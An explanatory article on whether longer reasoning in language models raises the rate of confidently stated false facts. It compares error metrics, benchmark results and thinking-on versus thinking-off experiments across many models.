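# Does longer reasoning make language models more likely to state made-up facts with confidence?

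## What the question means and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. These models often produce fluent but false statements, which most researchers call hallucinations. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning models are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors. People disagree about whether the extra reasoning also makes invented facts more common, partly because they compare different things and count errors in different ways.

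### Reasoning models and their chains of thought

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. A competition problem contains what a solver needs to reach the answer, but a model can recall a stranger's birthday only if training stored the date in its weights. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge.

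The text that a reasoning model generates between the question and its final answer is its chain of thought, or trace. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a learned society for AI research. In its trace, the model proposed 2011, then 2012, then 2014, went back to 2012, and ended with "I'm uncertain. I'll say I don't know." Its final answer was "I don't know". The right year was 1993, so every year in the trace was wrong, but the final answer contained no false claim. Factual statements inside a trace are intermediate claims, which the usual tests ignore because they grade only the final answer.

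OpenAI says its current models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per question, and it does not show users the raw text. Developers let users influence the length mainly through a reasoning effort setting, which takes a label from "none" or "low" up to "max", or a thinking budget, which takes a number of tokens. Researchers who run a model themselves can use a cruder method, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop thinking so that it continues. Zhao and colleagues did this with several open models.

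None of these settings fixes the length exactly. According to *Reasoning*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a testing tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat effort as a ceiling and may generate no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy, even at a high setting. A careful study therefore reports the number of tokens generated as well as the effort label. According to the same documentation, Anthropic and Google have deprecated token budgets in favour of effort labels, and users cannot switch thinking off on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Claude Fable 5 models. Nobody outside the companies can run the simplest experiment on those models, which is to compare their answers with and without thinking, so the evidence comes from other models, many of them older.

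### What makes a fabrication confident

A fabrication is a specific false statement presented as fact, whether or not anything like intent lay behind it. In spring 2025 a support bot for the programming tool Cursor told customers that they could no longer use the product on more than one computer. The company had no such policy. (Psychologists use a related word, confabulation, for false memories that people produce without meaning to deceive.)

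"Hallucination" is a looser term. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *HalluLens* that researchers have never agreed on a definition, and they distinguish two things that are often called hallucination. A model may contradict a text that the user supplied, as when a summary contains a claim missing from the original. Or it may invent something from memory, as when it describes the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Only the second kind matters here. Bang and colleagues also argue that a false answer need not be a hallucination. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but consistent with its training data. Most tests cannot make that distinction because they only compare the answer with a reference, so their counts of wrong answers include some mistakes that the model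 learned from its sources and did not make up.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as an untrue answer that the model gives confidently. But confidence can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a model is confident if it answers when it could have abstained (declined to answer). In a stricter sense, it is confident if it states the claim without hedges such as "I think" or "possibly". Confidence can also be measured as a number. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models to give a percentage confidence for each answer. In a separate experiment, they asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came back. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that three quarters of the answers it rates at 75% are right. The models they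 tested consistently overstated their confidence.

A model may hedge heavily and still be wrong, or flatly state an answer that it would give only a 40% chance of being right if asked. Most of the published numbers measure only whether an answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues, for example, count a wrong answer as wrong however much the model hedges it, so a rise in their error figure shows that a model gave more wrong answers, but not whether it worded them more confidently.

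### Three questions under one headline

News coverage tends to merge several claims. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, attributed more frequent errors to a new wave of reasoning systems. A year later Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) put error and confidence together in its headline. At least three questions lie underneath:

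- Do models trained to reason fabricate more than models without that training?
- Does switching thinking on make one and the same model fabricate more?
- Does a model fabricate more when it thinks for longer than when it thinks briefly?

Two models may differ in size, training data and their developers' policies on guessing as well as in how long they reason, so a gap in their error rates is not enough to show that longer reasoning caused it. OpenAI's widely quoted 2025 finding that o3 made more false claims than o1 is a comparison of this kind, between two models that both reason. Changing a reasoning setting on a single model keeps the weights fixed, so it gives much better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, though it doesn't show how training had already affected the model.

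The answers can point in opposite directions even within one study. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked models about them. The reasoning models they tested fabricated more than most of the others. Yet when they raised the effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, it fabricated less: asked where a non-existent term originated or was discovered, it gave an invented answer 73% of the time at low effort and 44% at medium. (They scored only the runs that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first, so the drop may be partly an effect of which runs survived.)

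Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern with GPT-5 mini. With no thinking, the model answered 82% of a set of factual questions wrongly. The error rate fell to 41% at low effort, with about 300 tokens of thinking, then rose by more than 15 points at high effort, with about 3,300 tokens. Whether thinking appears to reduce or increase fabrication therefore depends on whether a test compares no thinking with low effort or low effort with high effort.

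### Closed-book tests and their three outcomes

Researchers test what a model invents from memory with closed-book questions, which it must answer without a search tool or documents. For the GPT-5 mini figures, Zhao and colleagues used a sample from SimpleQA, a test that Wei and colleagues released in 2024. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Two people had to reach the same answer independently before a question was included, but Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the entries are still faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions with the same grades.

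SimpleQA's writers made the test hard by keeping a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. The test is therefore good for comparing models or settings, but an error rate of 50% does not mean that a model misleads its users half the time in ordinary use.

A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. How often models decline to answer depends partly on their instructions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis, tell models that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave most of their models a similar instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. Error figures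 from tests with different instructions are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Five ways to count the same answers

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. Researchers combine these counts in at least five ways. As an invented example, suppose one model answers the same 1,000 questions twice. With short thinking, it gets 300 right and 200 wrong and abstains on 500. With long thinking, it gets 320 right and 380 wrong and abstains on 300.

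| Measure | Formula | Short thinking | Long thinking | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + W + A) | 30% | 32% | Longer thinking gets more facts right |
| Answer rate | (C + W) / (C + W + A) | 50% | 70% | Longer thinking yields an answer more often |
| Hallucination ratio | W / (C + W + A) | 20% | 38% | Fabrications nearly double |
| Error rate when answering | W / (C + W) | 40% | 54% | Most of the model's answers are now wrong |
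| Guess rate when not correct | W / (W + A) | 29% | 56% | Without the right answer, the model now guesses more often than it abstains |

All five headlines are true. Zhao and colleagues point out that the hallucination ratio is the answer rate multiplied by the error rate when answering. With short thinking that is 50% × 40% = 20%, and with long thinking 70% × 54% = 38%. A model can therefore produce more fabrications by attempting more questions, by being less reliable on the ones it attempts, or both, and these call for different explanations. Both happened in the invented case. With long thinking, the model gave 200 more answers, and the totals rose by 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones.

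Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of p points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, short thinking scores 300 − 200p and long thinking scores 320 − 380p, so long thinking scores higher only if p is below one ninth. Long thinking is therefore the better choice for a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing, but not for a pharmacist, whose mistakes can harm patients.

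The guess rate when not correct can rise even if the number of fabrications stays the same. Suppose longer thinking had instead turned 200 of the abstentions into correct answers and left the 200 wrong answers unchanged. The model would be no worse, but its guess rate would rise from 29% to 40% because the same 200 errors would make up a larger share of the responses that weren't correct.

Artificial Analysis publishes this figure as its "hallucination rate", with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the 61% of questions the model did not get right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. In December 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model it had tested and a hallucination rate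 of 91%. The hallucination rate got more attention, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* had to explain that it did not mean 91% of the model's answers were false.

Other researchers use the same or similar words for different fractions. The "error rate" that OpenAI reports for SimpleQA is the hallucination ratio. Bang and colleagues report hallucination as a share of the questions a model did not refuse, which is the error rate when answering. Jung and Gonen's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions on which the model does not abstain. Their test asks about things that do not exist, so no answer can be correct and C is zero. The answer rate, the hallucination ratio and the guess rate when not correct are therefore equal on their test. Jung and Gonen's rate cannot be compared with a SimpleQA figure.

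Real models' scores also differ across these measures, as the invented model's do. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Both are reasoning models, and the older one was slightly more accurate but fabricated almost three times as often. In late 2026, different models led on different measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate when not correct, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones.

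## Error rates of reasoning and non-reasoning models compared

Much of the public argument about reasoning models and invented facts began in April 2025 with a table in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the company's report on the tests it ran before releasing the two models. Both had higher hallucination rates than their predecessor o1, which is also a reasoning model. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted on 21 April that the passage was getting a lot of attention. Researchers have since compared many more models on short questions, invented subjects and long answers, with mixed results.

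### The PersonQA figures

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, designed to draw out false answers. OpenAI had used it two months earlier for the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which includes results for two models that answer without long thinking, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI published only the accuracy and the hallucination ratio. We calculated the last two columns below from those figures, assuming that every other response was an abstention.

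| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Abstentions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1 (February card) | Yes | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1 (April card) | Yes | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

By the April figures, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. o3 did answer more of the questions, 92% compared with 63% for o1. If o3 had matched o1's error rate of 25% on those answers, its hallucination ratio would have been about 23%. More frequent answering therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 17 extra percentage points, and the higher error rate accounts for the other 10.

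The higher error rate does not show that o3 had less knowledge than o1. o1 abstained on 37% of the questions, probably mostly ones that were hard for it, and a model that attempts those will get many of them wrong. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. o3 scores higher only if a wrong answer subtracts less than about 0.7 points.

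o4-mini is a simpler case, since it got fewer questions right than o1 and more of them wrong. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world.

The table gives little support to the broader idea that reasoning models fabricate more than other models. GPT-4o had the highest hallucination ratio. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest and most knowledgeable model to date, had the highest accuracy and the lowest error rate when answering. How much a model knows seems to matter at least as much here as whether it reasons. The two rows for o1 also give reason for caution about small gaps. When OpenAI retested the current version of o1 for the April card, its accuracy was 8 points lower than the earlier result under the same name.

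The difference between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA. o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, while o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong and hardly ever abstained. GPT-4.5 again did better than both, with 62.5% right and 37.1% wrong according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*.

A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported fewer errors from a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, than from gpt-5-main, a fast model released alongside it. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong, while gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong. They answered almost equally often (95% and 93%), so the reasoning model's advantage did not come from abstaining more. OpenAI had trained the whole GPT-5 family to hallucinate less, which may have helped the two models to different degrees.

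### Twelve pairs of open models

OpenAI does not publish enough about its models to show what else changed between them. With open models, researchers can compare a reasoning model with the model it was built from, or with a closely related one. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 such pairs on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. It groups the pairs by how developers trained the model to reason. Some developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples of long reasoning. Others use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

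| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Both stages | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | Both stages | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | Both stages | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
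| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DeepSeek distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
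| LLaMA-3.1-8B → DeepSeek distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B → DeepSeek distilled version | Fine-tuning only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

("Distilled" means that developers fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1.)

All four models with both stages of training improved on both tests. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons from the other eight pairs. Yao and colleagues conclude that models with both stages are less prone to hallucination and that models with only one are more prone to it.

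Their data show something narrower, because they measured accuracy and not abstention. A model whose accuracy falls may be inventing more answers, or it may be saying "I don't know" more often. A model can also raise its accuracy by guessing at everything and getting a few guesses right. The problem is greatest on SimpleQA, where most of these models got fewer than one question in ten right and the table doesn't separate errors from abstentions. Some of the losses may not involve false facts. Yao and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone were more likely to get stuck repeating themselves or to give a final answer that did not match their reasoning, which could explain part of MiMo's fall from 45% to 16% on TriviaQA.

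Some of the gains are also small. GLM-4-Z1-32B improved by 0.6 points on SimpleQA, which is about 26 of 4,326 questions. The DeepSeek pair is not a true before-and-after comparison, because the researchers could not run the base model from which DeepSeek built R1 and instead used DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with further training of its own. The Qwen3-32B pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with thinking on and off. Thinking improved its results slightly on SimpleQA and by 4 points on TriviaQA.

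### Questions about things that do not exist

The reasoning models did worse than most of the others in Jung and Gonen's test of invented terms and names, where the ambiguity about abstention does not arise. On questions about invented technical terms, gpt-oss-20b at low effort fabricated answers 47% of the time, averaged over four types of question, and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 45% of the time. Four of the six non-reasoning models they tested most fully did so between 5% and 13% of the time.

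Mistral 7B fabricated 40% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B, the worst model in the comparison, did so 69% of the time. Jung and Gonen list neither as a reasoning model. They did not test the model from which DeepSeek made the distilled R1, so their data contain no pair like those of Yao and colleagues. Model size also complicates the comparison. The reasoning models were larger than the six ordinary ones, and Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter version fabricated more than its 14-billion-parameter version. Low fabrication rates can also reflect a general tendency to abstain, since the ordinary models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

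The wording of the question strongly affected the error rate. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated an invented term as real only 4% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, but made up a meaning 55% of the time when asked what the term meant. The model could evidently tell that many of these terms were unfamiliar, yet it often answered when the question implied they were real.

For questions about meaning, the fabrication rate fell to 41% when reasoning effort rose from low to medium. That figure excludes the fifth of runs that hit the token limit. If all of those had ended in a fabrication, the rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below the rate at low effort. For questions about where a term originated, only a quarter of the runs finished, which is too few to rule out an increase.

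Counting abstentions as safe misses some false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found false statements about related, real subjects in 11 of them. One model correctly doubted an invented "Delta Air train crash" but then described a train derailment in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, so researchers usually report the share that are true. Early reasoning models did badly on this measure. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models and two non-reasoning counterparts open-ended prompts from six test sets, such as requests for a biography. An automatic tool split each response into claims and searched the web for support. On average, it found support for 45% of claims from the reasoning model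 DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 51% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets.

QwQ's answers had more supported claims than its counterpart's (27 per response against 22), so its higher error rate may come partly from giving more detail. This explanation does not fit R1, whose answers had fewer supported claims than V3's and a larger share of unsupported ones. When GPT-4o judged the responses for overall helpfulness, it preferred QwQ's to its counterpart's 68% of the time and R1's to V3's 55% of the time, even though the QwQ and R1 answers had more false claims.

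DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests and worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible because the first tests measure how often a model can produce a single requested fact, and the second measure how much of the information it adds without being asked is true. A model could well get better at producing requested facts while including more unsupported detail in its long answers.

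Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reason by rewarding supported claims and helpful answers. The share of claims that were supported rose from 45% to 68%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. They checked the claims only automatically, but their result suggests that a long chain of thought need not lead to more false claims. Commercial reasoning models have also improved. On three long-answer tests, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the earlier o3, with or without web access.

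Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *HalluHard*. They asked models about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, followed up twice on each question, and told the models to cite sources for their claims. In the first three areas, a judging system looked up each cited source, reading the full text where it could, and counted the claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions. Every model did poorly without web search, partly because the questions are obscure and partly because an answer needs both a correct claim and a source that supports it.

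In several comparisons, Fan and colleagues ran the same model with thinking on and off. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 58.8% of the time with thinking off and 53.8% with it on, averaged over the four areas. With thinking on, its rate fell most for legal cases, from 46.4% to 33.5%, but rose by about a percentage point for medical guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate barely changed, going from 75.8% to 76.8%.

Fan and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on the legal questions. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low to high effort, but its number of hallucinated claims rose because it made more claims. The judging system, which checked at most five claims per response, found 1,184 Opus 4.5 claims to check at low effort and 1,454 at high. At the reported rates, about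 550 of these were hallucinated at low effort and 650 at high. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it thought longer, but its rate fell enough that its hallucinated claims dropped from about 590 with no thinking to 380 at high effort.

*HalluWorld* (2026) also compares models with thinking on and off, in a test where a reference world defines what is true. On the 12 hardest conditions, thinking lowered the average hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it raised the rate in several individual conditions.

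The best-known ranking of how accurately models summarize a supplied document comes from the company Vectara, which measures how often the summaries contain unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues cite that ranking as an early sign that reasoning models hallucinate more, but it is weak evidence about fabrication from memory. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Vectara has changed both the documents and the evaluation between versions, so its scores do not form one continuous ranking. They add that the choice of judging model can change how well automatic verdicts agree with human ones.

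### The spread among reasoning models in late 2026

By late 2026 all the leading models reason before answering, and they differ enormously in how readily they guess. In October and November Artificial Analysis reported these figures for its AA-Omniscience test:

| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
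| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Four reasoning models, all set to think hard, thus range from guessing on most of the questions they cannot answer correctly to almost never guessing. Since all four reason at length, something else must account for most of that range. Reasoning could still make each model more likely to guess, while other parts of its training raise or lower that likelihood much more. These results show that a strong reasoning model can avoid a high rate of guessing, but they don't show how often any of the four would guess without thinking.

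The contrast is smaller across all questions, because these models answer most of the test correctly. Artificial Analysis also scores models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which gives Gemini 4 Carbon 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 48. If those scores come from the same runs as the guess rates, Carbon answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and Opus 5.5 roughly 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers, whether through greater knowledge or luckier guesses, but also more than three times as many false ones.

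A low guess rate is not much of an achievement by itself, because a model can get one by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, however few it gets right. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning. Strong models have also improved on the combined score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The firm has since revised the test, so the two years' scores may not be strictly comparable, but a rise from near zero to 54 is far too large to fit the claim that better reasoning models inevitably make up more.

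### What it would take to isolate reasoning

Many of the models compared above also differ in size, readiness to answer or level of detail. In most of Yao and colleagues' pairs, the developers changed the training data, the rewards and the training method together, so any of these could have caused the gains and losses.

Yu and colleagues set out a test that would settle one version of the question: whether improving a model's reasoning comes at the expense of its factual reliability. Researchers would make one specified change, such as adding a stage of training or raising a thinking budget, and compare the result with a control. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. The change has the harmful joint effect if

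ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF,

where δR and δF are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that the researchers consider meaningful. They must choose both before they run the experiment, and the statistical uncertainty must be small enough that both conditions hold throughout the range of plausible values.

A comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models must hold everything constant except the change being tested. If the change is in training, both versions must start from the same base model and differ only in that training. If it is in how the finished model runs, the weights and other settings must be identical. Both versions must face the same questions and the same grader. Researchers must also measure reasoning ability directly, because a longer trace does not prove better reasoning. As an invented example, a team might train one copy of a model with rewards for solving mathematics problems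 and give a second copy matched training without those rewards. Suppose the team had set thresholds of 3 points for a gain in reasoning and 2 points for a loss in reliability. If the first copy then scored 10 points higher on a new set of problems but was 5 points less reliable on closed-book questions, and the samples were large enough, the team would have shown that the rewards improved reasoning and reduced reliability.

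Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard. None met it, and none would have even without the requirements on thresholds and statistical reporting. Yao and colleagues' pairs fail because several parts of training vary at once, and Chen and colleagues' comparison of existing models fails because both the models and the level of detail differ. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* that rewarding only correct final answers makes models fabricate more while they reason. They measured both mathematics and hallucination, but Yu and colleagues exclude their study because its training for reasoning and its training for factuality changed together. Another study switched thinking on in a Qwen3 model without changing its weights. Overall accuracy rose, although some right answers became wrong. However, the prompts and sampling settings also differed between the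 two conditions.

Yu and colleagues say that failing the test leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning is harmless. Few of the 58 sources set out to run such an experiment, so the lack of a positive result mostly reflects how researchers designed their studies. The test is also stricter than necessary for deciding whether longer reasoning causes fabrication, because a study must show both better reasoning and worse factuality to pass. If an experiment made the same model think longer and found more false answers, that would be evidence of harm even if nobody had measured the model's reasoning ability. Zhao and colleagues' result for GPT-5 mini between low and high effort is evidence of this kind.

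## How thinking helps a model recall facts, and where that help ends

GPT-5 mini gave half as many wrong answers on SimpleQA at low effort as with no thinking, even though most of the questions ask for a single fact and need no deduction. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest an explanation, using the capital of Australia as an example. A model that does not produce "Canberra" immediately may recall it by going through Australia's major cities and then thinking about purpose-built capitals. The idea comes from spreading activation, a 1975 theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve.

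Ma and Hewitt also forced three open reasoning models to leave their thinking empty. Average accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell by 6.9 points. The loss was largest for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 60% to 45%, while the smallest model lost less than a point on either set. When allowed to think, gpt-oss-20b used only about 94 tokens on average.

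### Stored facts that models fail to recall

If a model answers a question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

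The researchers test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", a fact by showing it the original Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and asking it to continue. In a second version, they follow the passage with a question asking for the bassist's name. They switch thinking off for both versions because a model that thinks might work out an answer it had not stored. The model responds eight times to each version, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct.

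The test for whether a model "knows" the fact is much stricter. The model gets four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions name Paterson and ask for the band. More than half of its responses must be correct on every one of the four. Calderon and colleagues ran this test on 13 models, with and without thinking. These are the results for five of them, as shares of all the facts:

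| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known | Not encoded and never known | Not encoded but known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

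GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

For the strongest models, the second figure rests on very few facts, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini is a better comparison because it had failed to encode 17% of the facts. Thinking recovered about half of the facts it had encoded but didn't know without thinking, and a fifth of those it had not encoded. The recovery rates somewhat overstate the benefit of thinking because they leave out facts that a model knew without thinking but got wrong with it.

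Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages (94.5% and 99.5%). Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. Thinking raised recall by 20 points for the first group and 11 for the second. Reverse questions showed a similar pattern. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking narrowed that gap to 2 points. In multiple-choice versions, models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better, so they could pick out answers that they failed to produce.

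In models trained to think, thinking made the answers to any one question more consistently correct. This would not have happened if thinking had only made the answers more varied, giving the model more chances to hit on the right one. When the researchers told Gemma 3 models, which have no such training, to reason step by step, the models produced at least one correct answer more often but were less consistently correct. Calderon and colleagues suspect that training to think explains the difference, although the models differ in other ways too.

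Calderon told VentureBeat that a larger model or more data does not help if the facts are already encoded (Dickson, 2026, *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*). But the Gemma results suggest that larger models can be better at recalling facts as well as storing them. Without thinking, the 1-billion-parameter model recalled about 6% of its encoded facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model recalled 47%.

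WikiProfile provides little evidence about when models abstain. The researchers instructed models to give only a concise answer and excluded the rare abstentions from the scores. A recall failure on this test therefore usually means that the model gave false answers, and when thinking recovers the fact, true answers replace them. Developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training, so the high encoding rates may not extend to obscure facts outside it.

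### Thinking on and off in the same model

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether thinking lets a model reach answers it would otherwise almost never produce. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let users switch thinking on and off. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

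The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and scored them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, but pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. At high k, the measure therefore shows whether a model can reach an answer at all, even if it rarely does.

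Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew, and thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k. If thinking had only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, the gap should have shrunk, because the models would have found those answers within 100 attempts without thinking.

The gains did not seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step. Thinking did not help noticeably more with the multi-step questions, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

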